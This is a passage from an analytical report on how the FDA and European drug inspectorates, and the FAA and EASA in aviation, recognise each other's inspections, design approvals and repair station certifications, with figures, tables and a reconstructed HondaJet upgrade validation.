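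The annex also has a *safeguard clause*, a treaty provision that lets a party act or inspect for itself despite having agreed to recognition. Under it, the FDA can inspect any factory in the EU, as long as it first notifies the other side in writing and lets the local authority join. The parties agreed that such visits "should be an exception from the normal practice". In law, then, the FDA is nearly as free to inspect Irish factories as it was before, but it now needs a reason to do what it used to do by default.

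The FDA often has a reason to inspect a European factory itself. FDA officials told GAO that a European report may not cover the part of the factory they care about, and that the FDA may have a tip from a confidential informant or expect a court case. Some products, such as sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, are drugs in the United States but cosmetics in Europe, so European drug inspectors may have no report on the factories that make them. European authorities also lack the staff to meet every FDA request in time, and when they can't, the FDA has to do the inspection itself. The trade article *FDA Inspections in the EU* describes one of the FDA's own visits, in May 2024, to the Italian company Originitalia, which makes over-the-counter drugs. The FDA later sent the company a warning letter.

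### Partial recognition and suspension

All the EU inspectorates passed the FDA's assessment for human medicines, but two passed only in part. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* page, its recognition of Malta does not cover sterile drugs, biological products or highly potent drugs. It recognises Slovakia only for factories that make a chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth and make nothing else. The FDA therefore has no duty to accept a Slovak report on an ordinary tablet factory. For veterinary medicines, it has limited its recognition of Bulgaria, Cyprus, Romania and Slovakia, in each case excluding sterile products.

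These limits help answer whether the FDA was free to fail an inspectorate while working to a deadline, because they show that it could also grant limited recognition. The FDA does not say when it set the limit on Slovakia, the last country it recognised. If it did so at the start, in July 2019, it met its deadline by recognising Slovakia's inspectorate for only a small part of the work.

Each side can also suspend an authority it has already recognised. It has to act in an "objective and reasoned manner" and give its reasons in writing. If the other side or the suspended authority asks, the joint committee that oversees the annex must promptly discuss what the authority has to correct. Suspension does not normally affect earlier reports. If the FDA suspended the Irish authority in June, it would still have to accept a report from March, unless it had health or safety reasons not to. The suspension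 would last until both sides agreed to lift it or the authority passed a reassessment.

There is no public sign that either side has ever used this power. The FDA's list includes the human-medicine authorities of all 27 EU countries and marks none of them as suspended. The United Kingdom left the list because it left the EU, and its separate agreement with the United States took effect on 1 January 2021. The lack of suspensions may mean that the inspectorates have kept up their standards. But instead of suspending an authority, the FDA can also refuse a single report or send its own inspectors, which avoids publicly embarrassing a European government.

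### Batch testing in the EU

The EU waives repeat batch testing for American medicines only if the qualified person, the expert responsible for releasing each imported batch, checks that the manufacturer both made and tested the product in the United States. Tablets made in India and tested in New Jersey do not qualify. Each batch also needs a certificate from the manufacturer that it complies with the EU marketing authorisation, signed by the person who released the batch.

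The waiver goes further than the rest of the agreement because nobody in Europe has to test the batch, and the evidence that the batch is sound comes from the company that made it. The EU trusts the FDA to make sure that American manufacturers test their products properly and report the results honestly.

### Vaccines, plasma products and new drugs

The agreement still does not cover human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma. The parties were supposed to consider adding them by July 2022. They did so but did not add them, and the FDA planned to return to the question in July 2025. In June 2026 the EMA still expected a decision "at a later stage". Until then, the FDA and European authorities can both routinely inspect the same vaccine factory. They must tell each other in advance and invite the local authority to join. The parties agreed to draw on these joint inspections when deciding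 whether to extend the agreement to these products.

The agreement also excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary immunologicals such as animal vaccines. It does not currently cover experimental medicines for clinical trials or advanced therapies such as gene therapies.

Inspections before a drug's approval have proved harder to share than routine ones. Either side can ask the other to carry one out, but the FDA wants to understand its partners' programmes thoroughly before it uses their pre-approval inspections. In December 2019 the two sides agreed to draw up a joint plan for assessing each other's pre-approval inspections, but the work was soon delayed, according to the trade article *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?*. The EMA (2025) warns companies that European inspectors may still need to visit an American factory to check something specific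 to a product.

Routine reports can still help the FDA review a new drug. In fiscal 2025 it used 69 partner inspections for this purpose, more than in any previous year. GAO found that in the three years to September 2023, the FDA used reports from regulators with whom it has no recognition agreement fewer than 20 times, compared with more than 100 times for European reports. FDA staff have to assess each non-partner report individually, and one three-page report had too little detail to use.

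### Factories in China and India

A recognised European authority may also inspect a factory in China or India that supplies both markets. Under Article 8(3), the FDA can choose whether to accept the inspection report and can set its own conditions.

The FDA began accepting such reports in March 2020, when the pandemic kept its own inspectors at home. It used about 30 of them in fiscal 2021 but fewer than five in fiscal 2023. FDA officials told GAO that European inspectors had also been travelling less, so there were few reports to use. They added that the FDA inspects more factories in China and India than other regulators do. Factories there are also more likely than those in Europe to have separate production lines or buildings for the European and American markets, so a European inspector may never see where the American drugs are made.

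The EU took longer to open this route. In 2023 its inspectorates were still testing it in a pilot (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Since 1 October 2025, European authorities have been able to rely on FDA inspections outside the United States. This is voluntary, and they decide case by case. Suppose a company applies to sell a new drug in Europe and plans to make it in India. EU inspectors would normally have to visit the factory while their colleagues assess the application. They can now postpone that visit if the FDA has recently inspected the factory. The EMA encourages companies to send the FDA's report early.

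The EU probably has more to gain from this than the FDA, because the FDA inspects more factories in these countries. The FDA carried out 302 drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2023. But separate production lines are a problem for the EU too, because FDA inspectors may have looked only at the line for the American market.

Recognising inspections by the Chinese and Indian authorities would save far more travel, since the two countries have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that make drugs for the American market. The FDA has not tried this, and its officials told GAO that neither country's regulator had enough capacity to oversee its own factories or a mature enough regulatory system. Recognition therefore saves the FDA the least work in the countries where it most needs help, because it relies on local inspectors who already do a good job.

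### How many inspections the FDA has avoided

By December 2019, just over two years after the agreement took effect, the FDA had deferred 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports, according to Abdoo. European authorities had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 at theirs. GAO later found that the FDA had replaced about 100 of its own inspections with European reports in fiscal 2019, more than 160 in fiscal 2020 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. The number dipped between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023 because European authorities inspected less during the pandemic.

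The FDA recognised 392 routine inspections by foreign authorities in fiscal 2025, according to its latest *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. It also recognised one for-cause inspection, the kind that regulators make after a complaint or another sign of trouble. Of the routine inspections, 368 were at factories in the EU, 24 were in the United Kingdom and none were in China or India. The table compares these figures with the FDA's figures for the year before.

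| Location of the factory | Routine inspections recognised, fiscal 2024 | FDA's own surveillance inspections, fiscal 2024 | Routine inspections recognised, fiscal 2025 | FDA's own surveillance inspections, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 177 | 207 | 368 | 199 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 34 | 24 | 45 |
| China | 3 | 175 | 0 | 211 |
| India | 9 | 163 | 0 | 186 |
| Other foreign countries | 7 | 311 | 0 | 256 |

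The rows show where the factories are, not necessarily where the inspectors came from. The FDA says in a footnote that the inspections were "likely a combination of in-country and third country" work. So either German inspectors or inspectors from another country, such as Switzerland, could have carried out a recognised inspection of a German factory. German inspectors are more likely, because the agreement mainly concerns authorities that inspect factories in their own countries, but the FDA does not give a breakdown.

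The FDA's own 199 inspections in the table include medical devices, which the agreement does not cover, so the table does not show that the FDA relied on others for nearly two-thirds of routine inspections in the EU in fiscal 2025. The FDA's quality report for the same year gives a fairer comparison because it counts only human drugs. It lists 103 routine and for-cause inspections in Europe, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Partner authorities carried out 61 of the year's inspections. If all 61 were in Europe, as the annual report suggests, the FDA carried out the other 42 itself.

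The two counts, 61 and 392, differ widely. The annual report also covers veterinary medicines and some biological products, but this made little difference the year before. For fiscal 2024, the FDA's annual report has 206 recognised inspections and its quality report has 198, according to the trade publisher GMP Publishing. The FDA does not explain why the counts then diverged so much. One possible reason is that it took the annual figures for 2024 and 2025 from different databases.

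The apparent doubling of recognised inspections in the EU, from 177 to 368, is also doubtful because the FDA's own surveillance inspections there fell by only eight. The 191 additional reports could each have saved a trip only if the FDA would otherwise have planned far more European inspections than it had the year before. Some of the increase may come from a change in counting, or from reports on factories that the FDA had no plans to visit that year. The agreement was probably saving the FDA about 200 inspections a year by 2023 and 2024, but it is hard to say how many it saved in 2025.

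### The shortage of American inspectors

The FDA can move inspections from Europe to riskier places only if it has enough investigators willing to go there. GAO found that the FDA had 51 vacancies for drug investigators in June 2024, up from 25 in November 2021. The main group of investigators has about 230 positions, and between October 2021 and June 2024 the FDA hired 105 people into it and lost 105. Most of those who left took other jobs within the FDA, often for the same pay and less travel.

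New investigators usually need two or three years of experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and more than a third of the main group lacked that experience. Seven of the nine positions in the FDA's China office were vacant. The agency did 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019, and officials partly blamed the drop on the staff shortage.

The agreement may have made the job of FDA investigator less attractive. Officials told GAO that because the FDA now needs fewer inspections in Europe, a larger share of its foreign trips are to India and China. These trips are longer and harder, and one investigator spent 41 hours in transit to reach an inspection in China. GAO recommended that the FDA plan how to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance, and the FDA's parent department agreed.

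India and China's share of the FDA's foreign drug inspections barely changed between fiscal 2019 (48%) and fiscal 2023 (49%), according to GAO. By fiscal 2025 it had risen to 68% (370 of 546), according to the FDA. The figures are only roughly comparable, because GAO's include pre-approval inspections and the FDA's do not. Part of the increase must also come from the FDA's return to China after the pandemic. Still, the increase is what one would expect if the FDA were moving inspectors from Europe to riskier places, as it promised.

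### Missing evidence about drug quality

All these figures measure inspections saved, not drug quality. The National Academies' review had found little data on results. In the news release *To improve public health medicine regulators worldwide should collaborate*, the National Academies pointed out that most agreements do not explicitly require anyone to evaluate the public health benefits. They recommended that regulators agree on indicators and use them to monitor each agreement, to eventually weigh its benefits against its risks and costs.

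The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) treats the origins of these agreements as part of the problem. It notes that the US–EU agreement had a public health goal but came out of trade negotiations, in which making trade easier was a prominent aim. The report's committee recommended that medicines regulators lead the design of future agreements. Three members thought this too weak and wanted regulators to negotiate and conclude the agreements themselves, without trade officials.

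The FDA accepted the criticism about data, and Abdoo said the agency was discussing other measures with the EU. In 2022 Congress expanded the FDA's annual reporting on inspections. The law now requires the agency to publish the number of foreign inspections it recognises, but not how many recalls or defects followed at those factories.

The FDA already has some of the data it would need to check whether factories it knows only from European inspection reports have more problems than similar factories it visits itself. Companies with approved drugs must report significant quality problems to it within three working days, and it received 4,059 such reports in fiscal 2025. The comparison would have to allow for risk. The FDA tends to send its own inspectors where it already suspects trouble, so a simple count could make European inspections look better than they are.

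## Validating an aircraft design between the FAA and EASA

The FDA had to assess 28 European inspectorates because each one inspects the factories in its own country. The FAA has an easier task with aircraft designs because EASA approves them for the whole EU, but neither agency accepts all of the other's design approvals outright. They sort designs and modifications by risk and novelty. Depending on the category, the second authority may do no work or may spend months on questions about particular systems.

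### The treaty, the annexes and the procedures

The US–EU aviation safety agreement has three layers. The top layer is the treaty, which dates from 2008 and took effect on 1 May 2011. In it, the two sides promise to accept each other's findings and approvals, on conditions set out in annexes.

The annexes are the second layer. The FAA's *U.S. - European Union Safety Agreement* page lists four, covering airworthiness and environmental certification, maintenance, pilot licensing and flight simulators. Design approvals come under the first, *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The Bilateral Oversight Board, the joint board that oversees the agreement, has amended this annex several times by its own decisions.

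The third layer is the FAA and EASA's 86-page working manual, *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*. The two agencies write it and can change it with two signatures. According to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page, the version in force is Revision 7 with Amendment 1. Revision 7 took effect on 18 November 2023 and the amendment on 10 June 2025. The amendment changes the documents that must accompany exported parts, so the rules for approving designs are still those of 2023.

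The treaty and the annex take precedence over the manual, which takes precedence over either agency's internal guidance. Engineers can therefore change how they share work without asking diplomats to amend the treaty, but they cannot remove Annex 1's requirement that each agency base its validation on the other's evaluations, tests and inspections "to the maximum extent practicable".

### Confidence before the agreement

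The FAA and European engineers had worked on each other's designs long before 2011. Until EASA took over design approval in September 2003, the United States had separate bilateral airworthiness agreements with individual European states, of the kind described in the FAA's 1982 circular. Certain design changes that French, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish applicants got approved before that date are still accepted under the current procedures.

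The treaty also required the FAA and EASA to determine that their certification systems were "sufficiently compatible in structure and performance" to support the procedures. This test resembles the EU's equivalence test for the FDA, except that both sides apply it. The manual records their conclusion but not the evidence for it.

The FAA and EASA systems are compatible but differ, most of all in how they use the manufacturer's own engineers. The FAA authorises *designees*, who may be individuals or units within a company, to make some checks on its behalf. EASA gives the whole design company an organisation approval. Each agency recognises the other's arrangement, and Annex 1 lets American companies follow US certification procedures instead of proving their capability under the European rules. So when EASA relies on an FAA finding, it may be relying on an engineer who works for the manufacturer.

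### Applying through the home authority

The HondaJet is a small business jet that Honda Aircraft Company builds in Greensboro, North Carolina. On 15 October 2026 EASA validated an upgrade for older HondaJets called APMG S, as Cardoso (2026) reports in *HondaJet APMG S recebe validação na Europa*. The package updates the avionics, adds a steering system that helps pilots keep the jet straight in a crosswind, and raises the maximum take-off weight by 300 pounds (136 kg). Cardoso does not say which route EASA used or what it checked, so the steps given here for the upgrade are reconstructed from the rules and from EASA's records of earlier HondaJets. The original jet's approval is better documented.

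Under Annex 1, the FAA and EASA each accept applications for a first approval only from companies in their own territory. Honda is a Japanese group, but its aircraft company is in North Carolina, so the FAA is the certificating authority. Honda cannot take the design to EASA first, even if it expects an easier review there.

The request for European approval also goes through the FAA, which checks that the product is eligible, confirms how the company has classified the project, and sends EASA the application package. For a complex project, the package includes the proposed European requirements, a compliance checklist, the drawings list, the manuals and a description of any unusual features.

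A company can apply to EASA after the FAA has finished or nearly finished its review, or it can apply to both at the same time. Waiting is riskier because EASA may then require new tests or design changes that nobody considered during the FAA's review. When the reviews run concurrently, the two authorities can settle such differences while the design is still changing, and may agree on a single set of requirements.

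Honda applied to EASA in February 2007, nearly nine years before the FAA certified the jet on 8 December 2015. EASA certified it five and a half months later, on 23 May 2016 (EASA, 2023). Most of the wait was for the aircraft itself, which Honda had hoped to certify in the United States in 2010.

### The certification basis and the two rulebooks

A design has to meet a list of requirements, its *certification basis*. The list is fixed at a date, so the company does not have to redesign its aircraft each time a rule changes. Each authority draws up its own list, but under Annex 1 the validating authority uses the airworthiness standards that were in effect when the company applied to its home authority. Otherwise a company that applied for European approval later would have to meet newer rules as well as different ones.

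When an aircraft has a feature that the rule-writers did not foresee, an authority can add a *special condition* to its standard rules. The HondaJet's engines sit on pylons above the wing, where the pilots cannot see them. The FAA therefore proposed to require a fire-extinguishing system, which its rules for small aircraft did not, as the trade magazine AIN reported in *FAA: Special Conditions Needed for HA-420* (2008). EASA's data sheet has a special condition on the same subject.

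EASA lists 27 special conditions for the jet, including some on bird strikes, brakes and high-altitude flight. It also lists eight *equivalent safety findings*, in which an authority accepts that a design achieves the aim of a rule by other means. One, on the strength values for materials, appears under the heading "FAA", which suggests that EASA adopted the FAA's finding.

The FAA can check on EASA's behalf whether the jet meets the 27 extra conditions, because a special condition only sets what the design must achieve. An importing authority can therefore insist on its own standards while leaving most of the checking to someone else.

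The FAA's engineers need to know where European rules differ from their own. Each authority publishes a list of *significant standards differences*. A difference belongs on the list if meeting the second authority's rule would require a design change, a change to an approved manual, more or different tests, or a limit on how the aircraft operates. The lists compare editions of the two rulebooks and do not depend on the aircraft under review. The agencies expect the home authority to check most of these differences itself, because both sides understand them well.

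### Three routes to approval

The procedures offer three routes. Under *acceptance*, the second authority issues nothing. When the FAA is the home authority, it still has to approve a change against both rulebooks, but it sends no application to EASA, which can ask for the data later. This route covers minor changes, most repair designs, equipment with its own standard authorisation, and many replacement parts. It also covers larger changes by the certificate holder if the home authority classifies them as Basic and they don't require a reissued certificate or data sheet.

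*Streamlined validation* applies to Basic projects that need a new or revised certificate. The second authority checks that the package is complete and cites the correct requirements. It then accepts the first authority's statement that the design complies, and issues its own approval.

*Technical validation* is for Non-Basic projects, which include every new type of aircraft and every new jet engine. New piston engines and propellers count as Basic unless they need new special conditions, exemptions or equivalent safety findings. A major change to an existing design is Non-Basic if at least one of these applies:

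- It affects an item on the validating authority's list of safety-sensitive subjects.
- It needs a new or amended special condition, exemption or equivalent safety finding.
- The home authority has classified it as "significant", for instance because it alters the aircraft's general configuration.
- It affects certain mandatory safety orders, such as one that the validating authority issued on its own initiative.
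- It relies on a method of showing compliance that the two authorities have not already agreed.
- It contains new technology.
- It uses existing technology in a novel way.
- It affects noise or emissions in specified ways, such as by requiring new tests.
- It appreciably affects the data that EASA approves for operating the aircraft, such as the minimum pilot training.
- The home authority decides for any other reason to treat it as Non-Basic.

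Technology counts as "new" only if it is new to the validating authority as a whole. If one EASA team approved a steering system three years ago, another team cannot demand a closer review just because its own members have never seen one.

Annex 1 also sets targets for how little the second authority should do and charge on each route.

| Route | Limit on the second authority's involvement | Limit on its fee |
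|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | None allowed | No fee |
| Streamlined validation of a design change | 4 working hours, with approval within 15 working days | 4 hours at the published rate, or the published fee if lower |
| Streamlined validation of a type certificate | 8 working hours, with approval within 20 working days | 8 hours at the published rate, or the published fee if lower |
| Technical validation with a work plan | 25% of the actions in a full certification | 25% of the fee for a full certification |

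### Who chooses the route

The company proposes a classification, the home authority confirms or changes it, and the validating authority must accept the result. If EASA believes the FAA has wrongly classified a change as Basic, it must still process the application as Basic and can only mark the file for later review.

Under this arrangement, the exporting country's regulator has a lot of power, because it decides how closely a foreign regulator may examine a domestic manufacturer's product. This saves time, since a quick route would lose most of its benefit if EASA first had to study each change to decide whether it qualified. But a mistake by the FAA could put a change into service in Europe before anyone at EASA had examined it.

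To protect the validating authority, a new aircraft always goes through technical validation, whatever the home authority thinks of it. For modifications, the main protection is the list of *safety emphasis items*, the subjects that an authority wants to examine in all products of a given class. Each authority writes and publishes its own list.

A subject can go on the list for any of four reasons. The standard may be new, or either authority may have little experience with it, so that applying it takes judgement. The two authorities' guidance may differ enough to affect safety. An analysis of safety data may point to a particular risk. Or the validating authority may already be acting on a known safety problem.

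The agencies want these lists to get shorter. EASA can move an item to a second part of the list when it is confident that the FAA understands the European method and will apply it correctly. EASA's requirement still applies, but the item no longer makes a project Non-Basic, and only the FAA checks it.

### The work plan and the second certificate

For a Non-Basic project, the validating authority acknowledges the application within 10 working days and asks for any missing information within 30. After reading the application, it may decide that it needs to do nothing more. Otherwise it writes a *work plan*, which lists the subjects it will examine and how deeply. The home authority checks everything else on its behalf.

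Suppose a new American jet has unusual brakes. EASA's engineers first attend a technical presentation, with the FAA present, to learn how the company plans to show that the brakes are safe. Before they can read a test report or watch a test, they have to add it to the work plan with a justification, and EASA's management has to approve it. The usual justifications are that the issue is new to EASA and needs judgement, or that an aircraft with similar features has had an accident or incident.

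EASA's pilots normally fly a new type as well, to become familiar with the aircraft, help settle questions about training and equipment, and notice problems that could not be found on paper. Under the procedures, they are not to repeat the FAA's compliance tests.

Once EASA has finished the items in its plan, it notifies the FAA. The FAA then certifies that the whole design meets the European certification basis, including the parts that EASA did not examine, perhaps three quarters of the aircraft. EASA then issues its own type certificate for the entire aircraft.

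Regulators normally check things unless they have a reason not to, so it is unusual to require an engineer to justify a check and get management approval for it. This suits two authorities that already trust each other. The danger is that an engineer with a vague worry about a system may be unable to justify it before seeing the data.

### Reconstructing the HondaJet upgrade

EASA would almost certainly have had to issue a document to accept the HondaJet upgrade. The jet's European data sheet lists its maximum take-off weight, so raising that weight requires a new edition of the sheet. EASA reissued the sheet for earlier HondaJet upgrades in 2018, 2021 and 2023.

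That leaves streamlined or technical validation. The FAA's draft evaluation of pilot training for the HondaJet is meant to determine what extra training and checking pilots need when they move to the APMG S version. If the upgrade also has an appreciable effect on the pilot training data that EASA approves, it is Non-Basic. Technical validation is therefore more likely, though EASA's review would probably be light.

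EASA had seen much of the package before. The original jet has a limit of 10,600 pounds, so an extra 300 would bring it to 10,900, which EASA has already approved for a later model, the Elite S. According to Cardoso, the steering system also came from the Elite S. In June 2023, EASA updated its data sheet for a new nosewheel steering system that owners could fit to some older jets. The 2026 package was new mainly in its updated avionics and in combining these features on the oldest airframes.

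On those assumptions, the work would have divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the upgrade | What EASA probably examined | What EASA probably took from the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Higher take-off weight | The new limits in the data sheet | Findings on structure, brakes and performance |
| Noise at the higher weight | The noise levels, and any new tests behind them | Work already done for the Elite S, if Honda could reuse it |
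| Steering system and avionics | Any new special condition or method of showing compliance | The remaining findings on the hardware and software |
| Flight manual and maintenance instructions | The changed pages | Approval of the final text |
| Pilot training | Whether European training requirements had to change | The application and supporting documents |

Noise is unlikely to have caused trouble. EASA keeps a separate noise record for each weight variant, and its noise data sheet (EASA, 2025) lists the Elite S at 74 decibels in the flyover measurement, against a limit of 89. Pilot training is different because the agencies have not agreed on a way to validate most of EASA's operational data, so the FAA forwards the company's application and EASA's experts do the review.

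### Settling disagreements

Suppose EASA's project manager asks to see the steering system's test reports, and the FAA's project manager replies that the criteria don't justify the request. Under the procedures, the FAA is supposed to challenge work outside the criteria, so the two managers would refer the question to their own superiors. If the superiors can't agree, the question goes up level by level to the Certification Oversight Board, which is made up of certification managers from both agencies. The board can decide the question or pass it to a group of specialists, and it reports anything it can't settle to the Bilateral Oversight Board.

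Each agency has the final say on what its own regulations mean, which should end many disputes sooner. EASA, for example, decides what a European brake requirement means, even if the FAA is checking the brakes. The boards then mainly have to settle how much checking the second authority may do.

Some disagreements recur because the agencies' rules differ. The agencies can take these to the Certification Management Team, which they run with the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. The team looks for a common solution so that the same disagreement does not come up on the next aircraft.

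The escalation procedure sets no deadline for an answer. Meanwhile, the validating authority withholds its certificate, and the manufacturer cannot deliver aircraft to customers who need that certificate. An authority that is in no hurry therefore has an advantage over one whose manufacturer has promised delivery dates.

### Keeping confidence

The agreement depends on both systems working roughly as they did when the two sides signed it. Each agency must therefore tell the other about significant changes to its legal responsibilities, organisation, standards, production oversight, or delegation of work to companies. The other can then ask for a meeting to discuss whether to amend the procedures. A reorganisation at the FAA can matter to EASA as much as a new rule, because EASA relies on the judgement of FAA staff.

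The agencies also sample each other's work. Once a year, the validating authority examines the documents for some of the approvals it accepted without review. It can do the same with streamlined approvals to check that the home authority correctly classified them as Basic. If the documents raise doubts, it can arrange a visit. When the Certification Oversight Board thinks it necessary, each agency can also send observers to the other's internal quality audits, and the FAA can observe EASA's inspections of national authorities.

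These checks have limited consequences. They test whether the other agency followed the procedures, and the results can lead to more training, a new safety emphasis item or a revision of the manual. But the agencies have agreed not to use them to question certificates already issued, unless they discover an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental requirements. This protects manufacturers from losing an approval over a clerical error. But it also means that if the FAA wrongly classifies a change as Basic and EASA finds out a year later, the approval normally stands.

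The FDA supervises European inspectorates more closely by requiring regular audits, while the FAA and EASA leave the number of samples to each other's judgement. But the aviation agencies have evidence that drug regulators largely lack, because an aircraft's faults show up in service and operators report them. Annex 1 requires the agencies to exchange the reports of failures, malfunctions and defects that they receive from certificate holders. An American company that reports a fault to the FAA also meets its duty to report it to EASA by doing so. Each agency must act on unsafe conditions in the products it certificated for as long as those products fly.

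### The Validation Improvement Roadmap

Much of this system is fairly recent. On 29 February 2016 the Certification Oversight Board approved the *Validation Improvement Roadmap*, which set out to replace comprehensive second reviews with a choice of routes based on risk. Its goal, in EASA's words, is to accept approvals and findings "without any further technical review". The sixth revision of the procedures put the quicker routes into practice in 2017. The *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap* of February 2023 aims to reduce the validating authority's work further. EASA grew more cautious about large American aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes, but the two agencies have continued to remove reviews elsewhere.

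Each authority tracks whether the roadmap works by recording how many projects it receives and how long it takes to approve them. For Non-Basic projects it also records working hours, and for new types it adds flight-test hours and the number of formal issues it raises. The Certification Oversight Board reviews these figures every year, but the procedures do not require the agencies to publish them. The HondaJet's five and a half months is a single case from before the new routes existed.

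Fees give the agencies a reason to meet their targets. The fee limits in Annex 1 take effect only when the Bilateral Oversight Board confirms that both authorities have reduced their involvement as planned. Until then, a June 2018 rule sets the price of a validation at 95% of a full certification. A manufacturer can therefore pay nearly full price for a review that relies mostly on work it has already paid for at home. The annex also cuts by about two-thirds the annual fees that EASA charges holders of European certificates for non-EU designs.

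The 25% target for technical validation is harder to verify than the others. It is a share of the "actions" in an equivalent certification, which the validating authority never carries out, so someone has to estimate the total. The procedures do require the agencies to agree on a baseline for working hours. A cap on effort also rewards doing less whether or not the home authority's work has improved, so it needs to be used alongside sampling and service data.

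### Simple aircraft and new types

The agencies have simplified validation most for small, simple aircraft. In October 2024 EASA's certification director wrote to the FAA to set up a lighter process, citing both agencies' limited staff for innovative and safety-critical projects (Daeschler, 2024, *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft*). The agencies updated the terms of this process on 25 February 2026.

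The process covers gliders, balloons, small conventional aeroplanes and small helicopters with a single main rotor. It generally excludes aeroplanes that fly above 25,000 feet or faster than Mach 0.6. The HondaJet, which reaches 43,000 feet and Mach 0.72, exceeds both limits. The process also excludes any aircraft with electric or hybrid propulsion.

For a low-risk aircraft, the validating authority reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions and the noise and emissions data, even if the design involves a safety emphasis item. The validating authority has two months to comment, and the home authority must then confirm that the manufacturer has dealt with the comments. The validating authority still gets involved if the aircraft needs a new special condition or a new method of showing compliance.

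Some of the savings also apply to other small aircraft, including jets like the HondaJet. If a change is not significant and involves a safety emphasis item without requiring a new method, the second authority should review only the manual and the maintenance instructions. This is another reason to think EASA's review of the HondaJet upgrade was brief.

The FAA and EASA still review aircraft manuals after handing over the review of wings and engines, because they expect different things of the manuals. They plan to remove the need for this review by recording every comment, training EASA's staff and European manufacturers in the FAA's expectations, and holding a workshop each year. If they have resolved the concerns after two years, they intend to stop reviewing the manuals routinely. Counting from the 2024 letter, the two years ended in October 2026. The next goal is to accept low-risk aircraft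 automatically, which would require the two sides to amend the agreement and the procedures, mainly because of noise and emissions.

This is a good way to build trust, because each side can see exactly what still worries the other and what would resolve the concern. It also starts where a mistake would do the least harm. It will be harder to repeat with electric air taxis and other unconventional aircraft, since neither authority has a long record of approving them. For those aircraft, working together early may help more than relying on a finished approval.

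In June 2026 the agencies announced that their leaders would regularly review progress on such aircraft, including certification paths, cockpit automation and data sharing (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). EASA is also trying to simplify its helicopter rules and bring certification closer to the FAA's, according to AIN's *EASA Strives to Simplify Rotary-wing Rule-making* (2026). When the agencies remove a difference between their rules, neither has to check it again on the next aircraft.

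## Recognising repair stations and factories in aviation

After the FAA and EASA have both approved a design, regulators still have to supervise the companies that build and repair the aircraft over the following decades. Under Annex 2 of the US–EU aviation safety agreement, an American airline can send a jet to Lisbon for an overhaul at a repair station that Portuguese inspectors supervise on the FAA's behalf.

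These inspectors do more for the FAA than Irish drug inspectors do for the FDA. They apply a list of American rules as well as the European ones, then recommend whether the FAA should approve the station. They therefore have to know another country's rules well enough to enforce them.

### Obtaining and keeping the second approval

To work on American aircraft, the Lisbon station must already hold a European approval as a maintenance organisation. It writes an English supplement to its manual explaining how it will meet the extra American requirements. The Portuguese authority approves the supplement, inspects the station, and sends the FAA its surveillance report with a signed recommendation. The FAA then issues its own certificate under its *Annex 2 Maintenance*, though its Administrator keeps some discretion. The certificate cannot cover more kinds of work than the European approval does.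 The FAA renews it after 12 months and then every 24 months, each time on a new recommendation from the Portuguese authority.

The same process works in the other direction. Pratt & Whitney's engine centre in Columbus, Georgia, is one of about 1,500 American repair stations with EASA approval, according to Aviation Week's *March Brings New EASA-FAA Maintenance Annex Guidance*. The FAA inspects such a station and recommends it to EASA, which issues a certificate valid for two years. EASA can decline if the station doesn't need approval for European work or if EASA lacks the staff to handle the application. Only about 400 European stations had FAA approval under the agreement in 2015, so the FAA inspects far more stations for Europe than Europe does for the FAA.

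### The special conditions

The two sides compared their maintenance rules and listed the differences that they thought significant. Each difference became a *special condition*, which a station must meet on top of its home rules. (In design approval, the same term means a requirement for an unusual feature of one aircraft.)

| Subject | EASA's conditions for American stations | The FAA's conditions for European stations |
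|---|---|---|
| Need for approval | Evidence of work on aircraft registered or designed in the EU, or on their parts | Evidence of work on US-registered aircraft, or on foreign ones operating under US rules |
| Management | A commitment to comply from the responsible manager | A signed and dated commitment from the responsible manager |
| Quality system | Independent quality monitoring of all the station's sites | A summary of the quality system, which must also cover the FAA's conditions |
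| Return to service | European procedures for aircraft, an FAA form for components | US procedures for aircraft, an EASA form for components |
| Repairs and modifications | Technical data with EASA approval | Technical data with FAA approval for major work |
| Reporting of faults | Reports to EASA, the design company and the customer | Reports to the FAA, including on suspected unapproved parts |
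| Instructions | The customer's full work order, including EASA's safety orders | The airline's maintenance programme, the manufacturer's manuals and the FAA's safety orders |
| Contractors | EASA-approved contractors, or the station's own responsibility for airworthiness | A list of contracted work, and final inspection by the station if the contractor has no FAA certificate |
| Staff | Training in human factors, such as why mechanics make mistakes | English for supervisors and final inspectors, and training in dangerous goods where relevant |
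| Sites | Covered hangars for major maintenance, and procedures for regular work elsewhere | Checks on additional sites, notice of changes at airport outposts, and procedures for regular work elsewhere |
| Other | A valid airworthiness certificate before an aircraft's release and, since 2025, a safety management system | Separate people to maintain and inspect critical items |

Many of these conditions concern paperwork, but the newest one requires a safety management system, which is an organised way for a company to look for hazards and reduce them before they cause an accident. The Bilateral Oversight Board made this a condition for American stations on 10 February 2025, as an FAA official explained in AviationPros' *EASA Part 145 Repair Stations Now Required to Implement SMS*. Stations that already had EASA approval were given until 31 December 2025 to set one up, according to NBAA (2025),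 the American business aviation association. They have to meet the standards of an FAA programme that is voluntary under American rules, so the agreement has made it compulsory for American stations with European customers.

The agencies can also cause trouble by reinterpreting an old condition. American stations use an FAA form to release the components they repair. In 2015 the agencies issued joint guidance requiring the same form for every new part that a station fitted, although US rules do not oblige manufacturers to supply it. As a workaround, the FAA let stations inspect new parts and issue the form themselves from 2016, but it withdrew that permission in 2022. In *Reminder* (2025), the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA), which represents the stations, blames the withdrawal on pressure from EASA. It argues that the original condition covered only the repair, and that the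 guidance had extended it to new parts. In 2025 the agencies revised their rules on parts documents again.

### How a national authority qualifies

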